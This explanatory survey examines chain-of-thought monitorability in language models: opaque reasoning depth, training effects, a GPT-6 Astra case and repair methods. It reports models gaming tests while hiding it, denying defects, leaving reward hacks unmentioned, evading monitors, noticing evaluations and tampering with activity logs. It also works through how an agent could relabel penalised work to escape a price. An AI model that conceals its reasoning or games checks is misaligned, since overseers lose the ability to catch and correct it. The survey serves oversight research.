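Opaque serial depth sets an upper limit on the serial work a model could do without writing, but it doesn't measure how much the model does. It also can't track the opaque share during training. A developer can train a model to do in a single pass what it used to write out in several steps, and Sheffield and colleagues count this as no change in depth. The model's reliance on its text could fall to almost nothing while its depth stayed at 5,160. The figure would also stay the same if the chain of thought turned into gibberish.

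A large depth figure can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is unusually deep for an ordinary text-reasoning model, mostly because each of its 61 layers performs two long rounds of normalisation, a routine rescaling of numbers. Each round adds about 100 to the depth, so together they add about 12,200. But a round works on only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it could hardly conceal any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their definition.

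The measure ignores parallel computation, so it would barely distinguish a single deep latent-reasoning model from a large group of them exchanging activations, even though the group could do far more unwritten computation in total. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the amount of computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

The case for relying on low depth depends on the most dangerous plans taking many steps to work out. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a model setting up an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company, which would probably require developing and revising a strategy. They accept that a model can do some harmful things with little serial reasoning, and low depth offers little protection against those.

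## What training and scale do to reliance on written reasoning

A model's design limits how much it can work out between one written token and the next, and training determines how much of that capacity it learns to use. In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on model-written text might affect two abilities. No-CoT capability is how well a model solves tasks when it must answer without writing out its reasoning. CoT controllability is how well it can follow instructions about what its chain of thought may contain.

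OpenAI's prediction that models will become harder to monitor is based on two proxies: no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without written reasoning, and controllability. Pretraining that made a model better at predicting text also improved its no-CoT capability, as did some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase controllability.

### Being able to skip the text, and skipping it

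A model that performs well without a chain of thought may still write out every step, just as someone who can multiply 17 by 24 in their head may still do it on paper.

The ability to reason without writing still matters because it determines which tasks require written reasoning. Suppose a model can do in its activations any task that would take a skilled person up to 6 minutes. If a plan would take that person 20 minutes to work out, the model has to write down at least part of its reasoning. If the limit rises to 40 minutes, the model could form the whole plan without writing any of it down. It might still write out its plans as before, but an overseer could no longer assume that it had to.

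Controllability matters for tasks above that limit, because the model has to write something and an overseer wants to know whether it could leave out the incriminating parts. OpenAI's tests measure this by instructing the model, for example, to avoid certain words. A model that can follow such an instruction has no reason to censor itself unprompted unless it has a motive of its own.

Monitorability is a more direct measure, because it depends on what the model wrote. In a common test, researchers plant a hint in a question, and a second model, the monitor, judges from the chain of thought whether the hint affected the answer. The score, called g-mean², is the share of affected answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of unaffected answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% scores 0.60. One that guesses at random with even odds scores 0.25,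 and one that flags everything scores zero.

Even this does not measure what share of the reasoning is opaque, because a model could settle on the hinted answer in its activations and then mention the hint while writing a justification. The monitor would be right that the model used the hint, although the text played no part in the decision.

### Better prediction and more unwritten work

Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, usually reported as a logarithm. To calculate this logarithm, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A token the model gave a 50% probability contributes 0.69, and one it gave 25% contributes 1.39, so a lower average means better prediction.

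Better prediction plausibly brings more unwritten reasoning. Suppose an invoice in the training data lists 14 chairs at $35 each, followed by a total of $490. The model can't insert its own working into the invoice, so to predict "490" it has to do the multiplication in its activations, and the loss falls if it succeeds. Human writing is full of results given without their working, so pretraining rewards opaque computation quite directly. Outcome-based reinforcement learning, by contrast, lets the model write notes before it answers.

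draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that lower perplexity in a base model, meaning a model fresh from pretraining, consistently goes with higher no-CoT capability in the finished model. The post asks all the leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

The correlation doesn't show that lower perplexity is the cause. Perplexity can fall because a model is larger, because it trained on more or better text, or because its architecture improved. A larger model does more computation per token, which alone could let it do more without writing. This may not matter much to an overseer, since a developer who lowers perplexity in any of these ways would probably get more unwritten reasoning too.

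The perplexity of OpenAI's models has recently been falling fast. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for using perplexity as a shared measure across developers and released OpenAI's measurements for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of data from the company's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to these measurements. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token therefore grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

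Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 hardly improved on the perplexity of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The improvement started with GPT-5.3. If perplexity drives no-CoT capability, that capability should have changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onward.

Results from the UK's AI Security Institute fit that timing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested before got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and a minute of competition mathematics may not correspond to a minute of planning or deception.

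The match in timing is only suggestive, since Astra may differ from its predecessors in architecture as well as perplexity. Mowshowitz also lists problems with the perplexity figures: the test set is small, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

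OpenAI's December 2025 evaluations studied scale in a more controlled way. OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. Larger models do more computation per token, so OpenAI expected them to be harder to monitor than smaller models of equal ability.

OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasoned at length could often replace a larger one that reasoned briefly, with slightly lower capability and much better monitorability. It calls the downside of this swap a "monitorability tax". The comparison is unusually relevant because the models reached similar results with different amounts of writing. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was far from the trend, so differences between training runs may explain some of the pattern.

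### Why studies of reinforcement learning seem to disagree

Reinforcement learning could increase or decrease a model's reliance on written reasoning. It searches for chains of thought that help the model reach a rewarded answer, which should keep useful reasoning in the text. OpenAI's December post also lists ways it could harm the written reasoning. A length limit encourages the model to write less, the model may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low rewards, and noisy training updates could make the text drift.

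OpenAI used 24 test environments to track monitorability through two of its large training runs. Monitorability rose in the first steps and then changed little. OpenAI acknowledges that two runs are a small sample, but each run shows how a single model changes during training, which a comparison of successive products does not. If the models had steadily come to rely less on their written reasoning, monitorability should have declined.

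Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, using two small open models with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. They rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting, and varied the training data. The table gives the gain in g-mean², averaged over both models. The early gain is the best score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, and the later gain is any further improvement over that early best.

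| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The method accounts for part of the contrast between the columns. Even if the scores only fluctuated at random, the best of several early scores would exceed the starting score, and later scores would not easily exceed that best. But the training curves rise quickly in most cases, so the early gain is probably real.

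Training does not always make a model easier to monitor. When the 4-billion-parameter model trained only on science questions, it became slightly harder to monitor on science and much harder to monitor on code. Instruction-following data, which requires the model to meet explicit constraints, helped most consistently, even when added late. After 600 steps on all the other data, 600 more on instruction-following data raised the smaller model's monitorability to a peak of 0.566, compared with 0.420 for training that never included such data.

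Training on harder problems worked less well. After 400 steps, the small model averaged 0.39 when trained on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 when trained on hard ones, the latter below what a coin toss would score. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model solved the hard problems so rarely that training had little to reinforce. Allowing longer responses during training also lowered the average, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192, even though the model's performance improved slightly.

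As monitorability rose, the models tended to attend more to the prompt and less to the written reasoning when answering. (Attention means the weights a transformer uses to pull in information from earlier positions.) Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create "a false sense of monitorability". A model that attends closely to the prompt will mention the planted hint more often, which raises monitorability, but its answer may still come straight from the prompt.

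They therefore ran a test that comes closer to measuring reliance. They swapped the conclusion at the end of a written draft and checked whether the final answer changed with it. In the 4-billion-parameter model, checkpoints with higher monitorability also followed the altered draft more often on most tasks, which suggests that the text was influencing the answer. In the smaller model, the relationship held for mathematics but varied elsewhere. The swap test is more trustworthy than attention weights, which are a poor guide to causes, but its results for the smaller model are inconclusive.

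Studies of how well models can control their chains of thought are harder to reconcile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced more than 13,000 tasks that each combine a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase or adding a given word to every sentence. Thirteen reasoning models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it.

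Larger models complied somewhat more often. But OpenAI found that compliance in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Eight months later, OpenAI's lifecycle study found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability.

| Study | What it measured | Change with more reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | monitorability | early rise, then little change |
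| Xiong and colleagues, February 2026 | monitorability | early rise on most data, then a stall or slight fall |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | controllability | more than tenfold fall in one small model |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | controllability | can increase |

Only the March and November results are in tension. The others are compatible because monitorability and controllability can rise together. A model that has become able to leave things out of its written reasoning on request may still include everything by default.

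Longer reasoning could explain part of the March result. An instruction like "use only lowercase letters" applies to the whole chain, so a single lapse means failure. If a model has a 99% chance of complying in each sentence, independently, it gets through a 100-sentence chain without a lapse 37% of the time and a 329-sentence chain 3.7% of the time. Compliance would therefore fall tenfold with no change in the model's control over any one sentence. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often lengthens reasoning, and the March study separately found that models had less control over their reasoning as they reasoned for longer.

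The training tasks probably matter too. A reward for correct sums doesn't reinforce following instructions about style, so a model may lose some of that ability as its reasoning settles into whatever form solves the most problems. Training that rewards instruction following could instead strengthen the ability, if the skill carries over from the answer to the chain of thought. Developers would then face a tradeoff, because Xiong and colleagues found that the same kind of data improved monitorability most. They did not measure controllability, so their results can't show whether it increased as well.

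Newer models seem to have more control over what they write in their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, the UK institute found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models leave content out in normal use.

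On this evidence, reinforcement learning does not generally cause models to do less of their reasoning in writing. When researchers tracked monitorability through training, it usually improved at first and then levelled off. The November finding is a reason to doubt that this will last, since models that can edit their reasoning could do so if something later rewards it.

### Learning from text that models wrote

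The remaining influence in OpenAI's study, model-generated data, is the least documented. OpenAI reports that such data can increase controllability, which might happen in at least two ways.

People seldom write out long reasoning while following a rule about how it must look. Models can produce any number of such examples, which give a new model practice that human text doesn't offer. Training on them may also change how a model treats its chain of thought. OpenAI's December post describes reinforcement learning as teaching a model that the chain is a private space where nothing it writes will count against it. A model trained on many polished chains of thought could instead learn to treat its own as another document written for a reader.

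*Monitorability Is Trainable*, which is mainly about a way to repair such damage, provides some related evidence. One of the models to be repaired had deliberately been made harder to monitor by fine-tuning on synthetic documents, which are texts that a model writes to order. The content of the documents presumably mattered more than who wrote them, but the result shows that ordinary-looking text can change a model's written reasoning even when training involves no reward.

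### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, to replace GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI also states that Astra is less monitorable. When adversarial tests instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI found no sign of steganography, in which a model hides one line of reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. It infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That follows if models still have to write out long reasoning, but the risk extends to tasks that need more reasoning as models become more capable without a written chain of thought.

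The same document reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. It was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its permissions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

When a model is flagged less often but has also become harder to monitor, it may be misbehaving less, or the monitor may be missing more. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80 of them. Astra would get 40 flags if it misbehaved in 50 tasks and the monitor still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught only 40%. This uncertainty matters more if the flagging relied heavily on the chain of thought. It matters less for OpenAI's tests of browsing and office work, which found fewer unauthorised transactions and less data loss, because those are visible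 in the model's actions.

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that as models misbehave less, tests that depend on catching misbehaviour have fewer cases to detect. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes models as possibly getting safer while becoming harder to monitor, and both could well be true of Astra. But outsiders have to take the claim that it is safer partly on trust, because the chain of thought was one of the better ways to check. OpenAI similarly writes that the results underline the need for ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought.

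### Whether the architecture is to blame

Shortly before the release, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new technique in Astra. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) wrote that models using the technique reveal less of their thinking, and warned that it could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Citing the same report, draganover describes Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer, a design that runs a token through the same layers several times.

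OpenAI's safety overview does not discuss Astra's architecture, so it neither confirms nor denies this. The November study, co-authored by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comes closest to a reply. It accepts that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki also co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to measure and report monitorability, and that he has since warned against a race into unmonitorability. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

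Critics of looping argue that the chain of thought was informative because a model had to write down its intermediate results to do long serial computation. Looping gives the model another way to do this, by multiplying the opaque serial depth of each token. On this view, a developer who adopts looping chooses to give up a safety property for performance.

Sebastian Raschka, by contrast, likens looping to ordinary scaling. This is a good answer to the claim that a few loops create a new kind of danger, but a weaker answer to the worry about monitoring, because OpenAI's study suggests that ordinary scaling also increases unwritten reasoning. If looping is just more scale, it should increase unwritten reasoning too. The critics, however, may be blaming the architecture for something that better pretraining would have caused anyway.

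One way to test the two explanations is to plot no-CoT capability against perplexity for models without loops and see where Astra falls. If Astra is close to the trend line, its architecture added little beyond better text prediction, though looping might be one reason the prediction improved. If it is far above the line, the architecture lets the model do more reasoning without writing it down than expected from its perplexity, and the critics are right to single it out. draganover argues that architectural changes can add to the effect of perplexity.

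### Signs of a change in use

Almost all of this evidence concerns what models can do, and there is less evidence about what they do when nobody has told them to hide anything. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网科技. In the March study, similar warnings had made models only slightly better at following instructions about their chains of thought. The two tests are too different to establish a trend, and a shorter chain isn't necessarily less informative.

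Models can also notice that they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A model that writes this down is being fairly transparent, but it may behave differently when it isn't being tested, including in how much reasoning it writes.

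Astra is not an isolated case, since Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessor. The UK institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute expected in May. But when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning about it stayed readable, and METR found no evidence that they had managed to falsify the reasoning itself.

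The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

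## Training methods that keep work on the legible path

Designers can make training favour the legible path by penalising use of the opaque one. A second case of the two-path model illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of this penalty. The prediction is still a times the legible input plus b times the opaque input.

In case A, the legible input is 1, the opaque input is 3 and the target is 1. Case B is the same except that the legible input is 0, so only the opaque path can supply an answer. Training minimises

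(a + 3b − 1)² + (3b − 1)² + λb²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Whatever the value of b, setting a to 1 − 3b removes the error in case A. The rest of the loss is smallest when b = 3/(9 + λ).

| λ | a | b | Opaque contribution (3b) | Error in case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 81 | 0.9 | 1/30 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

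As λ approaches zero, the opaque path produces the whole output, even in case A, where the legible path could produce it. At λ = 9, the opaque path contributes half as much, but the model's output for case B is off by 0.5. If case A were the only case, there would be no trade-off, because any positive λ would make the legible path produce the whole output.

This problem arises because both cases share one b. Suppose instead that the opaque path is a network that can respond to each case separately, with strengths b_A and b_B. A tiny penalty then divides the work almost ideally, since b_A goes to zero and, with λ = 0.01, the error in case B is only about 0.001. A penalty therefore adds little error when the opaque path can respond differently to inputs that need it and inputs that don't.

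### Weakening a side channel

Debot and Marra penalise disagreement between a model's normal prediction, which uses the channel, and its prediction in bottleneck mode, which doesn't. The penalty added to the loss is the difference between the two predictions multiplied by a weight β. If the model gives "young" a probability of 0.9 with the channel and 0.6 without it, the difference is 0.3, and a β of 0.5 adds 0.15 to the loss.

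This penalty targets information, whereas a penalty on b² targets size. The information penalty would change nothing in the two-case example, because the opaque input is 3 in both cases and replacing it with its average has no effect.

A model can reduce the disagreement by learning to reach 0.9 from the concepts, or by becoming less confident and outputting 0.6 both times. Where the concepts are sufficient and the predictor can combine them, the accuracy term favours the first option. This is why the penalty worked for digit addition in the designs with neural predictors but not in those with simple readable rules. On the celebrity photographs, whose attributes leave out information, users can choose how much accuracy to give up, but they can't tell in advance which β to use. Debot and Marra trained models with 13 values of β, including zero, and compared the results.

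The penalty applies only to the channel, so a model might move the hidden information into its concept scores unless there are precautions against leakage, like those Debot and Marra take.

Randomly dropping the opaque channel during training makes the legible path work without it, which limits the model's reliance on the channel. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* combines this dropout with a map of which concepts each class may depend on. "T-shirt", for example, may depend on "tops" but not on every other concept.

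In the two-case example, switching the opaque path off in half of the training steps gives a = 2/3 and b = 2/9. The legible path contributes much more than it did without dropout, when a was 0. But with the opaque path on, the predictions are 4/3 in case A and 2/3 in case B, each off by 1/3.

A more flexible predictor could avoid those errors and still rely on the channel. Debot and Marra's version of dropout sets the whole channel to zero, an input the predictor would otherwise almost never receive. The predictor could learn to use the concepts when the channel is zero and the channel the rest of the time, and the loss does not discourage this. In their comparison on the celebrity photographs, dropout reduced reliance on the channel only as far as it could without lowering accuracy, and the disagreement penalty reduced it further.

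Zabounidis and colleagues tried to make the channel carry only information that the concepts lack. One way to do this is to penalise correlation between the channel and the concepts, but that can miss combinations of concepts. If two concepts are independent and each is true half the time, their exclusive-or is uncorrelated with either one, although the pair determines it completely. A channel could compute this exclusive-or and incur no penalty. Penalising mutual information between the channel and the whole set of concepts would detect this, but mutual information is harder to estimate.

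Debot and Marra argue that separation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a prediction to rest on readable information. It isn't sufficient because a separated channel can still determine the answer from something unrelated to the concepts, such as the water behind a duck. It isn't necessary because a channel that duplicates the concepts does no harm if the predictor doesn't use it. Separation can also make the Concept Memory Reasoner fail, because its channel selects which logic rule to apply. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the task, a channel with no information about them can only select a rule at random.

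These are good objections to using separation as a measure of legibility. Separation still suits a designer who mainly wants users' corrections to work, because the channel no longer holds a copy of the value the user corrected.

### Shrinking the neural part, or adding it later

The "constrained network" in the earlier table of physics hybrids uses a method that Yin and colleagues call APHYNITY. In all six comparisons in that table, it gave more accurate physical parameters than a free network, though sometimes only slightly.

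The method assumes that the smallest network that fits the data goes with the correct equation, which isn't always true. Suppose the true force on a pendulum is 4s + m, where s is the known sine term and m is a term missing from the equation. If training sets the equation's factor to θ, the network has to supply (4 − θ)s + m. The average square of that output is smallest when

θ = 4 + (average of m × s) / (average of s²)

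If m is unrelated to s, the second part is zero and θ is correct. If m tends to oppose s, so that the second part is −0.5, training settles on θ = 3.5. The equation has absorbed the part of m that correlates with s, so a reader would get the wrong strength for gravity even though the model predicts perfectly.

Staged fitting trains the legible part first, freezes it, and then trains the opaque part on the remaining error. In the two-case example, training the legible path alone gives a = 1. The opaque path then needs to add nothing in case A and 1 in case B, but both cases share one b, so the best fit is b = 1/6. The predictions are 1.5 and 0.5, each off by 0.5. A network that can distinguish the cases would avoid this error. Baier and colleagues' staged ship model kept its accuracy with a tightly limited network.

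A bigger risk is that freezing the parameters after the first stage will make an error permanent. Parameters fitted without a network can shift to compensate for a missing term, as they did in Yin and colleagues' incomplete equations. Staged fitting is therefore safest when the legible part is already nearly complete.

In the closest test on concept models, Debot and Marra adapted a design in which the answer is the sum of a concept part and a channel part, and the concept part must also predict the answer by itself. This reduced reliance on the channel only slightly, probably because nothing kept the channel part small. Predictions from the attributes of a face leave a lot of error, and the channel part could grow large enough to overrule the concepts wherever that reduced the error.

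### Putting a price on opaque actions

In reinforcement learning, a designer can subtract a penalty from the reward each time the system takes the opaque path. In the earlier router example, where that path succeeded 80% of the time and the legible one 70%, any penalty above 0.1 gives the legible path the higher expected reward.

A penalty for using the escape hatch leaves it available for cases that need it. Suppose the legible path succeeds 30% of the time on some kind of task and the opaque path succeeds 80% of the time. With a penalty of 0.15, the opaque path still scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.30. A system that chooses optimally between the two never loses more than 15 percentage points of success rate on any kind of task, because it takes the opaque path whenever the gap is larger than that.

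The price applies to whatever the designer's software counts, so the system can earn more by doing the same work under another name. Suppose running a script costs 0.15, and the agent also has a free typed action that sends a note to another model, which can run scripts. If delegation succeeds 78% of the time, the three options are worth:

| Option | Success rate | Price | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
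| Typed actions | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Script | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Note asking another model to run a script | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

Training would move work into the notes. The log would show that the agent had stopped using scripts, but the work would have become harder to inspect. AutoThink moved reasoning into its supposedly direct answers, which was a milder case because people could still read that reasoning.

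An agent can also reduce its penalty by bundling commands into a script. If the penalty is 0.02 per shell command, ten short commands incur 0.20, while one long script that does the same work incurs 0.02. The penalty then pushes the agent towards the actions that are hardest to review. Penalizing each operation inside a script would help, if the software can identify them.

Audits can remove the incentive to relabel. If reviewers catch a disguised script with probability q and deduct F from the reward, the expected reward for delegation is 0.78 − qF. This falls below the typed actions' 0.70 once qF exceeds 0.08, so with a deduction of 1, reviewers need to catch slightly more than 8% of disguised scripts. That rate is modest, but reviewers must be able to recognise the disguise.

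### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Penalizing a model for using the opaque path works only if someone can count those uses, and no log records a language model's unwritten reasoning. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes teaching a model to skip its later layers when a token is easy to predict, which leaves less hidden computation available. The alternative is to reward the model for writing informative reasoning.

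Anwar, Bakker and colleagues do this in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, using an objective from their earlier paper *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). In the earlier paper, they used it during ordinary reinforcement learning to prevent damage to monitorability. In the newer one, they apply it in a separate stage after other training, without task rewards, behavioural labels or a monitor.

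The objective is the mutual information I(O; Z | X), the amount that the chain of thought Z reveals about the output O beyond what the prompt X already reveals. To estimate it, the researchers have the model write several chains for one prompt, each followed by an output. The reward for chain i is

(1 / length of output i) × [ln p(output i | prompt, chain i) − ln(average of p(output i | prompt, chain k) over all chains k)]

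Suppose there are four chains and each output is a single token. The model gives one output a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or 0.83. If the probability were 0.8 after each of the four chains, the reward would be zero.

Under this method, a model that ignores its chain of thought gets no reward, which is a more direct incentive to use the legible path than a reward for clear writing. But four sound chains that all lead to the same short answer also get no reward, so the model learns little from questions it always answers the same way.

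A cap on the reward removes the effect of differences among the most informative quarter of the chains, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. A penalty called conditional χ² (chi-squared) divergence limits how far the outputs that follow a given chain can drift from those of the original model. If the model began to write "river" to mean 7, the same text would lead to different outputs than before, and the penalty would rise. Training uses the reward to change only how the model writes its chain and the penalty to change only how it writes its output.

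### Repairing three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose written reasoning had become less informative for three different reasons. One was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model they had trained to write shorter chains of thought on science questions. After this training, a judging model's combined rating of its chains for legibility and coverage fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Post-training recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens.

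In one example, a multiple-choice question about neural networks, the shortened chain contained only a remark that many of the options were false, followed by the answer H. After post-training, the model checked the options one by one and reached the same answer. A reader could verify this elimination, but the example doesn't establish whether the model needed to write it out.

The recovery was smaller on other material, at 42% on a broad set of academic questions and 24% on AIME mathematics. These figures are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the method recovers most or all of the lost monitorability. A control that only rewarded longer reasoning was also competitive on this model, so much of the recovery may have come from letting the model write more.

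The other two models had learned to conceal misbehavior. A small Qwen model had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Another version of GPT-OSS-120B, acting as a customer-support agent, had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects and hide that it was doing so. The table gives percentages.

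| Model | Measure | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | programs that cheat the visible tests | 86.3 | 26.6 |
| Coding | programs that pass all the tests | 11.2 | 48.6 |
| Coding | cheating programs the monitor catches | 1.4 | 37.4 |
| Coding | honest programs wrongly flagged | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Support | defects the model denies | 55.6 | 24.5 |
| Support | denials the monitor catches | 39.5 | 93.1 |

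Uncaught cheating in the coding model fell from about 85% of programs to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. The support model improved a great deal but did not return to its behaviour before the synthetic documents, when it denied fewer than 1% of defects.

The chains' extra length does not explain the coding result. In a control with chains of about the same length (233 tokens compared with 237), the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

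The most informative experiment swapped reasoning between models. The cheating model wrote correct programs 12.0% of the time when given its own reasoning chains and 47.6% of the time when given the repaired model's, almost matching the repaired model's 48.2%. Almost all of the improvement was therefore in the reasoning text, and that text determined what the program did. Few other results show as clearly that training has put work on the legible path.

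The method also helped with undamaged models. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether the final response would be safe. One monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one set and by about 5 points on each of the others. The reasoning chains became slightly shorter on all three sets.

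Without the χ² penalty, the shortened model's accuracy on science questions fell from 46.6% to 27.4%, its chains almost quadrupled in length, and its monitorability declined. The coding model, also without the penalty, cheated less, but only 20.7% of its programs passed all the tests, and the monitor wrongly flagged 20.1% of the honest ones. With the penalty, accuracy mostly held steady or rose. The method still requires scoring every output against every chain in its group, which would need a lot of compute for agents that take many steps.

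### The objection to training the chain of thought

Many researchers oppose rewarding or penalising the content of a chain of thought, because a model may learn to write what scores well while doing something else. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning, the share of reward hacks (exploits of flaws in the scoring) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% rarer. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

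Such pressure does not always cause visible damage. OpenAI accidentally graded some chains of thought during reinforcement learning, then looked for signs that this had harmed monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes the earlier results as inconsistent and proposes a framework for predicting when monitorability will degrade.

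Anwar and colleagues reply that their method uses no monitor, so training can't teach the model to evade a particular one. They also checked whether the model gained more control over its reasoning. After adjusting for length, the shortened model followed instructions about the form of its chain of thought 6.1% of the time before post-training. Afterwards it did so 6.0% or 7.0% of the time, depending on the strictness of the χ² penalty.

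This objective addresses evasion better than it addresses text that merely looks right. Suppose a model works out "Tuesday" in its activations, writes "so it is Tuesday", and copies that into its answer. Replacing the chain with one that ends in "Friday" would change the answer, so the chain gets a high reward even though none of the reasoning took place in it. The objective only requires the answer to depend on something in the text, and a bare statement of the answer meets that requirement.

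The researchers anticipated that the chains might contain copied answers, so they deleted those answers and showed the monitors the rest. The monitors did almost as well. The remaining text is therefore informative to a reader, but this test doesn't show that the model used it to reach the answer.

Their tests of whether models use their written reasoning gave mixed results. Cutting chains short changed the outcome more after post-training than before for the coding and support models, but not on the sets of harmful requests. They also measured the share of chains with at least one passage that shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the shortened science model, this share rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, with 95% intervals of 31–44% and 35–49%. On moral judgements with a misleading cue, it rose from 24% to 32%, again with overlapping intervals. These gains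 are much less certain than the gains in monitorability. The swapped-reasoning experiment is stronger evidence that models use their reasoning, but it tested one small model on short programs.

### Training only the output

Even when the reward leaves out the chain of thought, training on outputs can make that reasoning less honest. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. First, the same network writes the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Second, the reasoning influences the output, so if innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to outputs that score well, reinforcement learning strengthens that reasoning along with the outputs.

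Suppose a grader penalises a coding agent whenever its final message mentions skipped tests. The agent may learn to leave skipped tests out of the message, and then out of the notes it writes beforehand, even though nobody graded the notes. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* reports that two countermeasures improved monitorability in two of three settings, with comparable or better task performance.

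Rohin Shah commented on a preliminary version of the research, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori et al., 2025). He pointed out that it used a single task and a form of cheating that probably required little or no reasoning. A model can easily drop text it doesn't need, but the same pressure would hurt its performance on tasks where it has to write out the steps to succeed.

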